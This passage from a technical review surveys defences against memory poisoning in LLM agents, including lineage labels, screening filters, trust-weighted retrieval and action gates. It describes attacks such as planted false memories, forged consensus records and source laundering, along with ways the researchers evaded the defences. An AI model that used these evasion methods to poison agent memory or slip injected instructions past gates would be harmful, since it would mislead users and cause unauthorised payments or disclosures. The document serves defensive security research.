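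Alternatively, a second language model can score how much each parent influenced the new item. This should avoid many false alarms, but it adds a model call to every write, and the scoring model has to read the attacker's text. Ouyang and Hou mark that text as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. They also limit the model to 20 candidate parents and 2,000 bytes of each. If the software keeps only the beginning of a long web page, a notice about bank details further down might never reach the scoring model. When the connection to the scoring model fails, MemLineage assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe this as the safe response, but it can be unsafe under their own rule, because the new item does not inherit distrust from a parent whose weight is at or below the threshold.

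The last method measures how strongly the agent's model attended to each parent while it wrote. Attention means the internal numbers that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Only a company that runs the model itself can read these numbers, so the method can't be used with most commercial models. Ouyang and Hou consider this the strongest of their methods but leave testing it to later work.

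### Why long chains need a lower threshold

An agent may summarise a web page, summarise that summary a week later, and so on. Ouyang and Hou model a scoring model that starts out confident and gives each successive link a lower weight. The weight of the link created by the Kth rewriting is

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The tests covered seven thresholds (0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1) on chains of one, two, three and five rewritings. The last column below shows the highest threshold at which the untrusted label reached the end of the chain.

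| Rewritings (K) | Weight of the last link | Highest tested threshold that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.309 | Not tested |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

MemLineage compares each weight in the chain with the threshold separately, rather than multiplying the weights together. The link with the lowest weight therefore decides the outcome, and in this example that is always the last link. With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four rewritings because the fourth link's weight, 0.309, is just high enough. The fifth link has a weight of 0.216, so the label disappears and the item becomes trusted. A higher threshold makes the label easier to lose, so raising it would not add safety.

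Ouyang and Hou say that a system allowing five rewritings needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. According to the formula, any threshold below about 0.216 would work. Their figure is lower because 0.10 was the highest value they tried below 0.216, and the next was 0.30. They also say that a test with one rewriting would suggest a ceiling of 0.30, but 0.50 works in their own results, and any threshold below 0.9 works according to the formula. Choosing a threshold from a single rewriting, which they warn against, could therefore be a worse mistake than they claim.

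The falling weights are an assumption, because Ouyang and Hou scripted the scores instead of taking them from a real scoring model. Chain length made no difference in two of the four score patterns they tried. A real scoring model would compare each summary with the text it came from, and the fifth summary could resemble the fourth as closely as the first resembled the web page. Long chains would still be riskier, because one low score is enough to lose the label. If each link independently had a 95% chance of scoring above the threshold, all five would do so about 77% of the time.

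Lowering the threshold brings back the false alarms that the scoring model was meant to prevent. At a threshold of zero, any estimated influence from a web page makes the new item untrusted.

*MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, deducts a fixed amount of trust for each transformation of an item, including 0.10 for a summary, up to a total of 0.65. Repeated summarising makes an item less trusted, whereas in MemLineage it can make a claim from an unknown source look trustworthy. MAP-Graph's approach seems safer when an item has been rewritten many times, but it penalises even an accurate summary of a trusted document.

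### How well MemLineage worked

Ouyang and Hou tested an undefended agent, one that checked signatures but not lineage, and one with all of MemLineage against three kinds of attack. The first follows AgentPoison, with entries from an outsider who has no registered key. The second follows MemoryGraft, which plants false records of past experience, and the agent signs the planted entries itself. In the third, the attacker places suggestive material in an outside source and the agent's own summaries turn it into something harmful, so the attacker's payload is never put directly into memory.

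| Defence | Outsider's entries | False experience | Harmful summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures stop only an attacker who has no key. In the other two cases, the entry has a valid signature because the agent wrote it. MemLineage blocks the resulting action because the entry's lineage leads back to an outside source.

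These perfect results are weaker evidence than they appear because the test harness is deterministic, with a scripted agent and an attacker who follows a fixed sequence and does not adapt to the defence. Repeating the test a thousand times gave identical output, which shows that the software is consistent but not how often a real attack would succeed. MemLineage also set every weight to 1 in this test, the simplest weighting method, so the results provide no evidence about the scoring model.

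Ouyang and Hou also tried a two-session version with live models. The agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither did so with MemLineage, but the samples are small, and the upper limits of the paper's 95% intervals are 16% for the first model and 28% for the second. A third model, GPT-5.2, never tried to send the email, even without a defence.

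The researchers then used AgentDojo, a public test suite in which hidden instructions are used to try to hijack agents with simulated tools, such as a bank account. They tested six combinations of a banking task and an attack. The standard attack succeeded in only one of the six without lineage, so they also tested an agent designed to treat records in tool outputs as trusted instructions. All six attacks succeeded against that agent with no defence or with signatures only, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

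The change from six to zero shows that checking sources can protect an agent even when its model doesn't resist the attacks. The test didn't cover whether labels survive summarising, because AgentDojo's tasks have no memory between sessions. When MemLineage only refused suspicious calls, the agent completed two of the users' six banking tasks, the same number as with no defence. It completed four when MemLineage replaced the attacker's recipient or amount with the value from a trusted bill. Those values came from the benchmark's own answers, but a real company would have to connect the agent to an authenticated source of bills.

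MemLineage let all four harmless workflows in the scripted test run. In one, the agent used an untrusted document to answer a question, which MemLineage allowed because answering questions was not on its list of sensitive actions.

Recording and checking sources adds little time. Writing an entry took a median of 214 microseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 718. Together they took less than a thousandth of a second, while a call to a large language model usually takes a tenth of a second or more. These figures leave out the extra model call for scoring parents, which would take far longer than everything else combined. Storage could also matter. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), which records the database columns behind each stored result to control who may see it, reports that its records take up four to eight times as much space.

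Ouyang and Hou did look for ways around their own defence, and three worked against the default settings:

- The agent writes a note without listing the untrusted parent, and the software has no recent retrieval from which to fill it in.
- The attacker's material has a weight of 0.20, below a threshold of 0.30, while trusted parents have high weights.
- Five rewritings wear the weight down to 0.216, again below a threshold of 0.30.

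Stricter settings closed all three gaps. With them, the software refuses sensitive actions based on a note with no parents, counts any positive weight, and uses a lower threshold for repeated summaries. The first setting also blocks legitimate instructions that a user saved directly, because they have no parents either, so the user would have to confirm them again. Louck argues that attackers can evade lineage in any case, and proposes tying an item's authority to its origin instead.

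### Missing and mistaken labels

A company that adds provenance to an existing memory store will have many old notes with no history. It could sign them all today, but the signatures would only show that nobody had changed them since. Treating them as trusted would preserve any poisoned notes already there. *MAP-Graph* gives items without a recorded source a source trust of 0.80 out of 1, so a note with no history can outrank one whose record correctly shows a source rated 0.50. It seems safer to let old notes inform answers but require confirmation before they affect a payment. Users would find this tedious, but a company could reduce the burden by starting with notes that contain account numbers, addresses or standing instructions.

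The record for an imported document needs to name the uploader and the outside source separately, and each chunk in the search index has to keep both. If an employee uploads a supplier's PDF, the software can verify that the employee uploaded it, but the supplier wrote it, and someone else may have edited it before the upload. A single "user" label would give the supplier's text the employee's authority. Ouyang and Hou classify collections of third-party documents as external, which is sensible for payments but doesn't distinguish between a signed contract and a page from an unknown website.

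Tools cause a similar problem when they return material from several sources. A genuine email search tool may return a stranger's message next to one from the finance director. Ouyang and Hou call tool results "semi-trusted", but none of the four trust levels in their record corresponds to that, so a developer has to choose a higher or lower one.

Louck proposes a rule for tools whose inner workings the software cannot inspect. The output takes the lowest trust level of anything the agent passed into the call. It counts as trusted only if all the inputs were trusted and the tool is on a list of approved authorities. The list matters because an employee's search query is a trusted input even when the results come from strangers. A supplier database could reasonably be on the list, but an email search tool shouldn't be. As a result, any message the email search returns is untrusted, even if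 the finance director wrote it.

Finer labels could preserve some of that authority. *LMLineage* (2026) estimates how much each source contributed to each sentence in an agent's output. In one recorded session, it attributed a sentence 66% to a tool result and 34% to the model's own knowledge. Such estimates could help an investigator, and in a demonstration they traced a destructive command back to a poisoned web fragment. But a source's percentage may have little to do with how much harm it can cause. Most of the accounts assistant's note could come from the model or the employee's request, while the part that matters, the account number, comes entirely from the web page.

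Some labels will be wrong, for example when an attacker takes over a trusted tool. Louck suggests authenticating each tool and raising an alert when its claimed and verified identities no longer match. That would catch an impostor, but not an attacker who controls the genuine supplier database. The signature would then protect the wrong label just as it would a correct one. Correcting the label means writing a new record for the entry, then following the lineage to every later note that inherited the mistake.

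## Screening stored text and ranking it by source

An origin label has no effect until some part of the system uses it. Software can treat items differently at two points before the agent acts. When the agent writes to memory, a filter can inspect the text and reject anything that looks dangerous. When the agent retrieves from memory, the ranking step can put trusted sources first. To protect the accounts assistant, the filter would have had to reject the note about the supplier's new bank details, or the ranking step would have had to put the supplier's real details above it.

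In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested both defences on Aegis Memory, Quantify Labs' memory system for agents. Karunanidhi works for the company, though several of the results are unflattering to the product.

### What screening catches

Aegis checks text in four stages. The first checks length and format, the second looks for passwords, card numbers and other secrets, and the third applies fixed rules for phrases typical of prompt injection. An optional fourth stage uses a language model to check whether the text is an injection.

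Karunanidhi compared Aegis with other detectors on direct attacks, indirect attacks, and NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks.

| Detector | Direct attacks flagged | Indirect attacks flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
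| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all stages, with Haiku | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% recall with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate covers only the first three stages. With the language model included, it is 3.5%. Both rates are far below 42.8%, at which an agent would lose about two in five harmless notes that contain suspicious words.

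Haiku alone caught more attacks than the full pipeline, with the same rate of false alarms. The earlier stages are faster, taking tens of microseconds compared with about 200 milliseconds for the DeBERTa-based detectors, so a company can run them on every write and save the language model for text that is untrusted or already suspicious. The injection-detection rules caught none of the indirect attacks. All 155 indirect attacks that Aegis flagged before the language-model stage contained strings that looked like passwords or keys.

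According to Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory* page in May 2026, by default the system left its language-model stage off and flagged suspected injections rather than rejecting them.

Some filters combine several warning signs into one score. For example, Sunil and colleagues' filter deducts a fixed penalty for each sign, such as the words "ignore previous" or code that launches other programs. The agent can store only text whose score stays above a threshold.

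Screening works best on text that is openly harmful. Without a defence, the planted entries in *MemPoison* pushed agents towards the attacker's answer in 55–67% of cases, depending on the model. Cleaning the stored text reduced this to 27% overall, with rates of 8% for openly harmful entries, 30% for entries that did harm only in combination and 37% for dormant ones. The agents still completed 93% of ordinary tasks correctly.

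### False statements with nothing to detect

Karunanidhi then planted false statements that contained no instructions. The test used LongMemEval, a public benchmark that hides the answer to each question among about 50 past chat sessions. Aegis stored each exchange as a memory and retrieved 15 memories per question. The model Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those memories or say that they did not contain the answer.

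For each of 120 questions, another model made up a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it and reused the question's wording. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the false memory gives the number as 15. Nobody refined the false memories to get past the filter or rank higher.

The screening pipeline rejected none of the 360 false memories. They made up 1.2% of the corpus, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first for every question, and on average three of the 15 retrieved memories were false.

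Karunanidhi divides 0.300 by 0.850 to get a "utility retained" of 35%. This measure is more informative than the attack success rate, because a memory can become useless without producing the attacker's answer, for example when false entries crowd out the evidence.

The attack was more targeted than the 1.2% figure suggests. The attacker knew every question in the test and planted three memories for each, so the attack would probably be much less effective on questions the attacker had not anticipated. If Aegis was set only to flag suspected injections during the test, that may partly explain why there were no refusals.

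Stricter settings would hardly have helped, though. "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" looks exactly like a true memory, and a filter could reject it only by checking it against the right number. Karunanidhi argues that this limits any filter that sees only the text. The argument seems right, and it also applies to a note that a supplier has changed banks. A filter that could also search the memory store might detect that one entry gives 15 and another gives 20, but it would still need a basis for choosing between them.

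### How far trust can outweigh similarity

If screening lets false statements through, ranking has to deal with them. Aegis gives each candidate memory a score:

score = w_s × sim + w_t × t + other terms

Here sim is the memory's similarity to the request, t is the trust value of its source, and w_s and w_t are their weights. The other terms include the memory's age and how useful it has been. The trust value is 0 for untrusted sources, 0.5 for unknown ones, and 0.7 to 1 for trusted ones. The user's own conversations had a value of 0.7 in this test.

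Suppose an untrusted memory competes with one from the user's own conversations, and the other terms are equal. The untrusted memory ranks higher if

w_s × sim(untrusted) > w_s × sim(own) + w_t × 0.7

Subtracting w_s × sim(own) from both sides and dividing by w_s gives

sim(untrusted) − sim(own) > (w_t × 0.7) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the similarity advantage that an untrusted memory needs to overtake a trusted one. (The paper's text has this inequality the wrong way round, but a figure caption has it right.)

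Quantify Labs shipped Aegis with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories repeated the questions' wording, so their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence, enough to outrank it. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45. This raised the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, so a lead of 0.32 in similarity was no longer enough to outrank the genuine evidence.

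| Test | Accuracy | Utility retained | Share of retrieved memories that were false | False memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false memories | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False memories, no trust weighting | 0.300 | 35% | 20% | 100% |
| False memories, trust weight 0.15 | 0.317 | 37% | 20% | 87% |
| False memories, trust weight 0.35 | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The small improvement at the shipped setting could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The improvement at the higher setting is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015), but it recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

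### When the answer comes from an untrusted source

All the untrusted memories in that test were false, so any rule that ranked them lower would have looked good. Karunanidhi therefore built two more corpora.

In the first, about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless exchanges unrelated to the question. With a trust weight of 0.35, accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.700. Karunanidhi acknowledges that this result overstates the defence's benefit, because ranking untrusted memories lower also cleared away irrelevant material.

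The second corpus contained no false memories, but the exchanges that held the answers were labelled untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 without trust weighting and 0.0417 (five correct answers out of 120) with it. No memory containing an answer ranked in the top 15 for any question. Most of the model's responses (96.2%) were statements that it could not answer.

The collapse happens because every untrusted memory loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points relative to the user's own memories, while a perfect match with the question earns only 0.45. Any of the user's own memories with a similarity above 0.456 beats even a perfect untrusted match. It takes 15 such memories to keep untrusted material out of all 15 places, although Karunanidhi writes that one is enough. A store of about 250 exchanges on related topics usually contains that many.

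This corpus is an extreme case. Karunanidhi estimates that a system which gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted channels would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. That could still be a serious loss for the accounts assistant, which looks up delivery terms on suppliers' websites. It might save the terms and then be unable to find them again. An attacker could also hide accurate information by arranging for it to arrive through an untrusted channel.

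Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight works in this formula, because one large enough to stop an attacker who copies the question's wording will also hide genuine untrusted evidence. The experiments covered only two pairs of weights and one embedding model, so this conclusion rests partly on the arithmetic. It is still plausible, because even a margin of 0.32, just enough to stop this attack, would hide genuine untrusted evidence whenever 15 of the user's own memories came within 0.32 of it.

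*MAP-Graph* multiplies similarity by trust instead of adding them, which makes the penalty proportional to similarity, but the same conflict remains. Suppose the true memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82. The true one ranks higher only if the system gives the false one less than 61% as much trust. Genuine evidence from the same untrusted channel gets the same discount, so a genuine memory with a similarity of 0.80 would score below 0.49 and rank below fully trusted memories that are much less relevant.

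A language model can also judge each retrieved memory along with its source. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the judge discards any instruction that didn't come from a trusted source. It also looks for untrusted claims that it cannot verify and for contradictions with trusted information. This would probably catch the false bank details if the real ones were also in the store. But a genuine claim from a new supplier's website may be just as hard to verify, and the agent would lose that too.

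All of these methods need accurate labels. When Louck tested attacks that disguise where a memory came from, scoring memories by trust failed 68% of the time.

### A cap on untrusted memories

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted. If the system retrieves 15 memories and the cap is 20%, it would admit at most the three best-matching untrusted memories and keep the other 12 places for trusted ones. An attacker who planted a hundred false memories would still get only three places. Genuine evidence from untrusted sources would also have a chance to appear, because the system would no longer lower its score based on its source.

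However, the false memories in the main test took three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have excluded none. A cap of one would have removed two and probably left the third at the top of the list. A cap that low could also remove evidence the agent needs. In the corpus where the answers were untrusted, untrusted exchanges took up about half the places before trust weighting, and some questions require the model to combine facts from several exchanges.

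False and genuine untrusted memories would also share the same few places, and false ones would often take them because an attacker can write them to match the question. Karunanidhi did not build or test the cap, and no later paper appears to have tested it.

### Comparing memories with one another

In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to detect bad memories by comparing what memories lead the agent to do. Their example is "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which sounds reasonable but is harmful when the agent has to deal with a phishing email.

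For each request, A-MemGuard retrieves several memories and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, measures how much each chain differs from the rest, and drops any memory whose chain differs too much. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares the plan with these lessons and has the agent revise the plan if it resembles one of them.

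The version of *A-MemGuard* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML repeats the original claim that the method cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage of the AgentPoison attack on a health-record agent, where success fell from 100% to about 2%. The attacker still got the intended result in 6–36% of tests, depending on the set-up. For a question-answering agent, that rate fell only from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against an attack that used only ordinary queries, as MINJA does, the rate fell from about 67% to between 23% and 26%. The defence also reduced the health-record agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83.0% to 71.3% in one set-up, although accuracy rose in several others.

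A later test on MPBench, reported in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), found smaller benefits. A-MemGuard cut attack success from 26.7% to 13.1% on GPT-5.6-terra, but only from 49.8% to 41.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Using a language model to clean the memories lowered it only to 24.2% and 48.2%, respectively.

The comparison works better when the agent retrieves more memories. When Wei and colleagues increased the number from two to eight, the attacker's success rate fell from 42% to 4% and accuracy rose. Without such a check, retrieving more memories can be harmful. Sunil and colleagues found that doing so revived their attack, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that retrieving five memories instead of 15 kept many planted memories out of unrelated conversations. A developer therefore needs to choose the number of memories and the defence together.

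Every extra memory also needs its own line of reasoning each time the user asks for something. *MEMSAD* (2026) avoids this repeated work by looking for unusual entries when the agent writes them, which takes about two milliseconds per entry. The paper did not test the two methods against each other.

A-MemGuard assumes that most of the memory is genuine, which may not hold under an attack like Karunanidhi's. That attack planted three false memories per question, so where only one exchange held the true answer, a majority vote could favour the false one. A-MemGuard also has nothing to compare when the system retrieves only one record, and the version tested in *MemForm* (2026) then skips the check. This could easily happen with a supplier the accounts assistant has never paid before.

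### Forged agreement

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARMA, an attack designed to create a false majority by forging the agent's records of its own past decisions. The attacker plants three entries stating that another system has already validated a batch of patient data, then adds ten more that cite a growing number of earlier successful runs. When the agent next has to import data, the forged entries make the checks seem unnecessary.

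FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on a health-record agent with each of three models, and neither a keyword filter nor A-MemGuard made any difference. It was less effective where the agent could see competing evidence. A-MemGuard reduced FARMA's success rate from 52% to 46% on question answering and from 48% to 38% on shopping. The comparison runs used an empty memory, so the forged entries may have had few genuine records to compete with, which would make it especially hard for a consensus check to work.

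The researchers' own defence, SENTINEL, has five layers. The first four use keywords, source labels, a distrust threshold and a second list of suspicious phrases. Removing any one of these four made no difference. Removing the fifth, the Reasoning Guard, raised the attack's success rate on the health-record agent from 0% to 100%.

The Reasoning Guard gives an entry a score from 0 to 1 for each of five signs of forgery:

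- It reads like one of the agent's decision records but came from an outside or unknown source.
- It cites more earlier runs than the store contains.
- It uses many stock phrases, such as "established pattern".
- It claims a perfect record over a large number of runs.
- It begins like a typical forged record.

Each sign contributes up to a fifth of the total score, and the guard rejects entries that score above 0.5. Two signs at full strength give 0.4, so an entry must show at least three to be rejected. The guard stopped FARMA completely on the health-record and shopping agents and reduced it to 6% on question answering. It rejected none of 326 genuine records.

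These results give little evidence of how well the guard would work against an attacker who knows how it works. The researchers took the guard's list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates, and the guard gave no significant protection when they paraphrased those phrases in the attack. However, FARMA assumes that the attacker can label the entries as the agent's own verified work, which would be much harder if ordinary software assigned the labels according to how each entry arrived.

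Attackers can easily reword poisoned text, so some defences look at who writes to the memory and when. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, flags groups of entries that share writers, arrive in bursts or come from similar contexts. Across 12 attacks, the full system raised the median share of poisoned entries it detected from 30% to 100% and made 67.8% fewer calls to a language model. Grouping does not help against an attacker who needs only one entry, because there is no group to flag.

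*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps a trust score for each agent that writes to a shared memory. The score is α / (α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. α starts at 2 and β at 1, so a new agent has a score of 0.667. In one test, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. The lower score would limit what the agent could do later, but it would have added its first false entries while its score was still high.

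### Letting old memories expire

Many memory systems favour recent entries or delete old ones, but age is a poor guide to whether an entry is true. A two-week limit would have removed the accounts assistant's note before the payment three weeks later, but a one-month limit would not have.

Favouring recent entries can help an attacker. Suppose a memory's weight halves every 90 days. The supplier's real account number, saved two years ago, would keep less than 1% of its original weight, while the false number, saved three weeks ago, would keep about 85%.

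It seems better to let an entry's source and usefulness affect how long it stays. *Forget to Improve* (2026) describes an agent with limited storage that ranks its memories by

(V − λH) / b

where V is the estimated usefulness of an entry, H is its estimated harm, b is the share of the storage budget it uses, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. When H ignored where entries came from, injection attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, because the poisoned entries looked useful. When a doubtful source counted as harm, none succeeded, whether the attacker planted two entries or 15. Poisoned entries that had already got in fell to a fifth of their former presence within three rounds, and genuine ones stayed. Forged source labels weakened the defence, and setting λ above 4 made the agent discard useful memories.

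An agent can also retire memories that lead to poor results. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores a checker's assessment of each past task with the memory that came from it. It uses these assessments to give risky memories less weight and retire those that are outdated or in conflict. It outperformed the strongest competing memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a lead of 5.3–7.9 percentage points on web tasks. Those tests measured ordinary performance, so they don't show how well it would resist an attacker.

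A company could apply the same idea by setting unconfirmed notes from web pages to expire within days and keeping contract terms until someone replaces them. The false account number would then disappear unless the attacker planted it again.

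## Limiting the actions a stored item can authorise

Filtering and ranking reduce the number of false notes that reach the model, but some will get through. A company can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do with a note. For example, the accounts assistant could use the note from the web page to tell an employee that the supplier may have changed banks, but not to fill in the account number on a payment.

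A stored item can inform an answer without being allowed to trigger a payment, a disclosure or a deletion. An action gate enforces this limit. It is a check outside the model that decides whether a proposed action may run, based on the origin of the items that led to it. The gate doesn't need to judge whether a note is true or looks suspicious. It also avoids the main drawback of ranking by trust, because the agent can still find and read information from untrusted sources.

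However, the gate needs to know where each item came from, and agents often lose that information.

### How a claim loses its untrusted origin

Source laundering happens when an item's untrusted origin is lost because an agent summarises the item, a tool repeats it or several untrusted sources agree on it. Louck describes these three routes, and the false account number could be laundered through any of them.

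When the assistant saves "Supplier has new bank details" in its own words, it launders the number. If the software records only that the assistant wrote the note, a stranger's claim appears to be the assistant's own. A summary can even make a stranger's claim look like a user's instruction. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitors, and the agent saves this as the user's own workflow.

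A tool echo occurs when a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied. Suppose the assistant copies the new account number from a web page into the comments field of the supplier database. When it looks up the supplier a month later, the genuine database returns the number. The label "supplier database" is accurate, but it doesn't show that the number came from the web page.

In false corroboration, the attacker makes it look as if several independent sources support one claim. If the attacker puts the same account number on two web pages and in a PDF, the assistant might save three matching notes. A system that counts matching notes would treat the number as well supported, even though the attacker wrote all three sources.

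### CaMeL and FIDES

Researchers had already designed action gates for agents working within a single session. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels inputs by source and checks those labels before each tool call. CaMeL keeps the plan separate from the data, so if an employee asks about delivery terms, text on the supplier's website cannot add a payment to the plan. If the plan does include a payment, the gate can refuse an account number that came from a web page.

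*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which tracks labels while the agent works and can hide selected information from the model that plans its actions. The planning model can pass a web page to another tool without reading it, so the page cannot influence the plan or lower the trust level of everything the model does next. FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely on the AgentDojo test suite, with what the paper calls a modest loss in utility.

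Both designs track information during a task. If the assistant saves the account number as ordinary text, the label disappears when the session ends, and the next session starts with a note that looks clean. Ouyang and Hou criticise FIDES for this. A developer could store the labels with the notes, so the problem is more a limit of scope than a flaw in how these systems work. But agents with persistent memory also rewrite notes repeatedly, combine material from many sessions and may rely on an approval a user gave months earlier.

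### Matching a claim's authority to the risk

Xu and colleagues designed the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) for agents with persistent memory. It gives each source one of six trust levels. From lowest to highest, these are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The software assigns the level based on the channel, and the model that writes the note cannot change it.

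Let q be a claim in a note that could supply part of an action, such as the account number for a payment. Let o₁ to oₙ be the observations that support it. PPMF limits the claim's authority as follows:

auth(q) ≤ min{auth(o₁), …, auth(oₙ)}

A claim has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. PPMF applies this rule to each claim separately, so delivery terms that the employee typed and an account number from a web page can have different levels of authority in the same note. A claim can gain authority only if the software has recorded an approval for the same user, target, type of action and scope.

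The authority an action requires depends on its risk:

| Type of action | Examples | Minimum authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effect | Sending an email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Making a payment or booking | User-confirmed |
| Credentials | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

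Before a tool call runs, PPMF identifies the notes behind it. If the call names specific notes, PPMF uses those. Otherwise, it compares details such as account numbers, web addresses and file names with the records attached to each note. If several notes match, PPMF judges the call by the least trusted one. If the match is partial or missing, it treats every retrieved note as being behind the call. To prevent tool echoes, PPMF gives a trusted tool's output the trust level of the least trusted data that went into it.

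The false account number would have external authority, and a payment requires user-confirmed authority, so PPMF would stop the payment. Someone would also have to confirm a reliable number from the company's own supplier database, because it counts only as coming from a trusted tool. A note with no recorded source would have too little authority even to support a search.

### What PPMF's tests found

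Xu and colleagues asked six open models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to summarise material that included attacks, then gave the agent a task in which it could act on the summaries. Their laundering rate is the share of cases in which a summary presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. On tasks derived from AgentDojo, the rate ranged from 95.8% to 100% across the models.

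The attacks on those tasks succeeded less often, with rates of 5.2–49%. Xu and colleagues warn that a low success rate doesn't make a laundered memory safe. The low rates may also reflect the quality of the summaries more than the agent's resistance to attack. With summaries from the largest model and no defence, the agent completed only 4.2% of harmless actions, so the summaries may have left out details it needed for any action. With PPMF, the agent completed every harmless action. PPMF's gate can only refuse actions, so it can't have caused that improvement. The improvement probably came from the memories, which were written differently in the PPMF tests.

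On the researchers' synthetic tasks, attack success rates ranged from 26.7% to 100%. With the largest model's summaries, the rate was 93.3%, and a prompt-injection filter did not change it. A filter for risky content reduced that rate to 20% but also blocked half the harmless actions.

Telling the summarising model to keep track of sources didn't help by itself. When the notes included sources but the system had no gate, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with one model's summaries and 100% with another's. Source labels may have no effect on an agent's actions if the agent only reads them.

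With PPMF's gate in place, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in any of the main tests. These included a set of 3,680 web pages, about half of them malicious, on which the prompt filter let through 60.9% of attacks. This result depends on correct source labels, genuine confirmations and accurate risk labels. Forging 10% of the confirmations allowed 8.8% of attacks to succeed, and mislabelling 10% of risky actions as read-only allowed 11.2% to succeed. Missing source labels let no attacks through, but when 20% were missing, only 81.4% of harmless actions could run.

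The zero also partly reflects the test's design. Every harmless high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation, and none of the attacks did. A gate that checks for confirmations will separate the two groups perfectly unless it has a fault or fails to find the right record. The tests did include some failures to find the record. With 20 distracting memories in the store, the agent could complete 79.4% of harmless actions if it retrieved ten memories, and 99% if it retrieved 20. The results suggest that the matching works, but they don't show how often a real user would have to confirm an action.

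### TMA-NM, step by step

Louck proposes a similar system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). Unlike PPMF, it lets information from a trusted tool cause an action without the user's approval, and it can accept untrusted information when trusted sources confirm it.

TMA-NM begins with origin binding, in which a monitor labels each new item by the channel it came through. Items from the user or a trusted tool may cause actions, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and untrusted outside material may not cause actions.

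An item derived from untrusted content is also untrusted. If the assistant summarises an untrusted page, the summary is untrusted. If the assistant passes that summary to a tool, the monitor treats the tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool is reliable.

When the agent proposes an action, the gate reads the value that matters most for security, such as the account number in a payment, and follows these steps:

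1. If no untrusted item in the retrieved memories supports that value, it allows the action.
2. If an untrusted item does support it, the gate looks for trusted sources that confirm the same value. It allows the action if it finds at least two that are independent of each other.
3. If there are too few, it looks for the user's approval of this exact action. It uses up the approval and allows the action.
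4. Otherwise, it refuses.

Confirmation by two sources is called elevation, because it raises the authority of an untrusted item. Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and do not share an upstream data source. The company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service might qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

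The user's approval covers one tool, value and amount, and the gate accepts it only once. If an attacker changes the account number after the employee approves the payment, the approval becomes invalid. TMA-NM also records each write, elevation and decision in a tamper-evident log, which helps investigators but doesn't block anything.

The first step leaves a significant gap. If an attacker takes over the supplier database and changes an account number, the monitor labels the number as trusted, the gate finds no untrusted item behind it, and the payment goes through. Louck presents the two-source requirement as a limit on the damage from one compromised channel, but the requirement applies only when an untrusted item supports the value. For the same reason, the gate's rule as written would also let through an account number that the model had invented. A company could close both gaps by requiring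 two confirmations or an approval for any account it has not paid before.

### What the three theorems prove

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority by laundering it. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to item x, and L(x) the same item after any series of laundering steps. The defence is non-malleable if, for every item and every such series,

D(L(x)) ≤ D(x)

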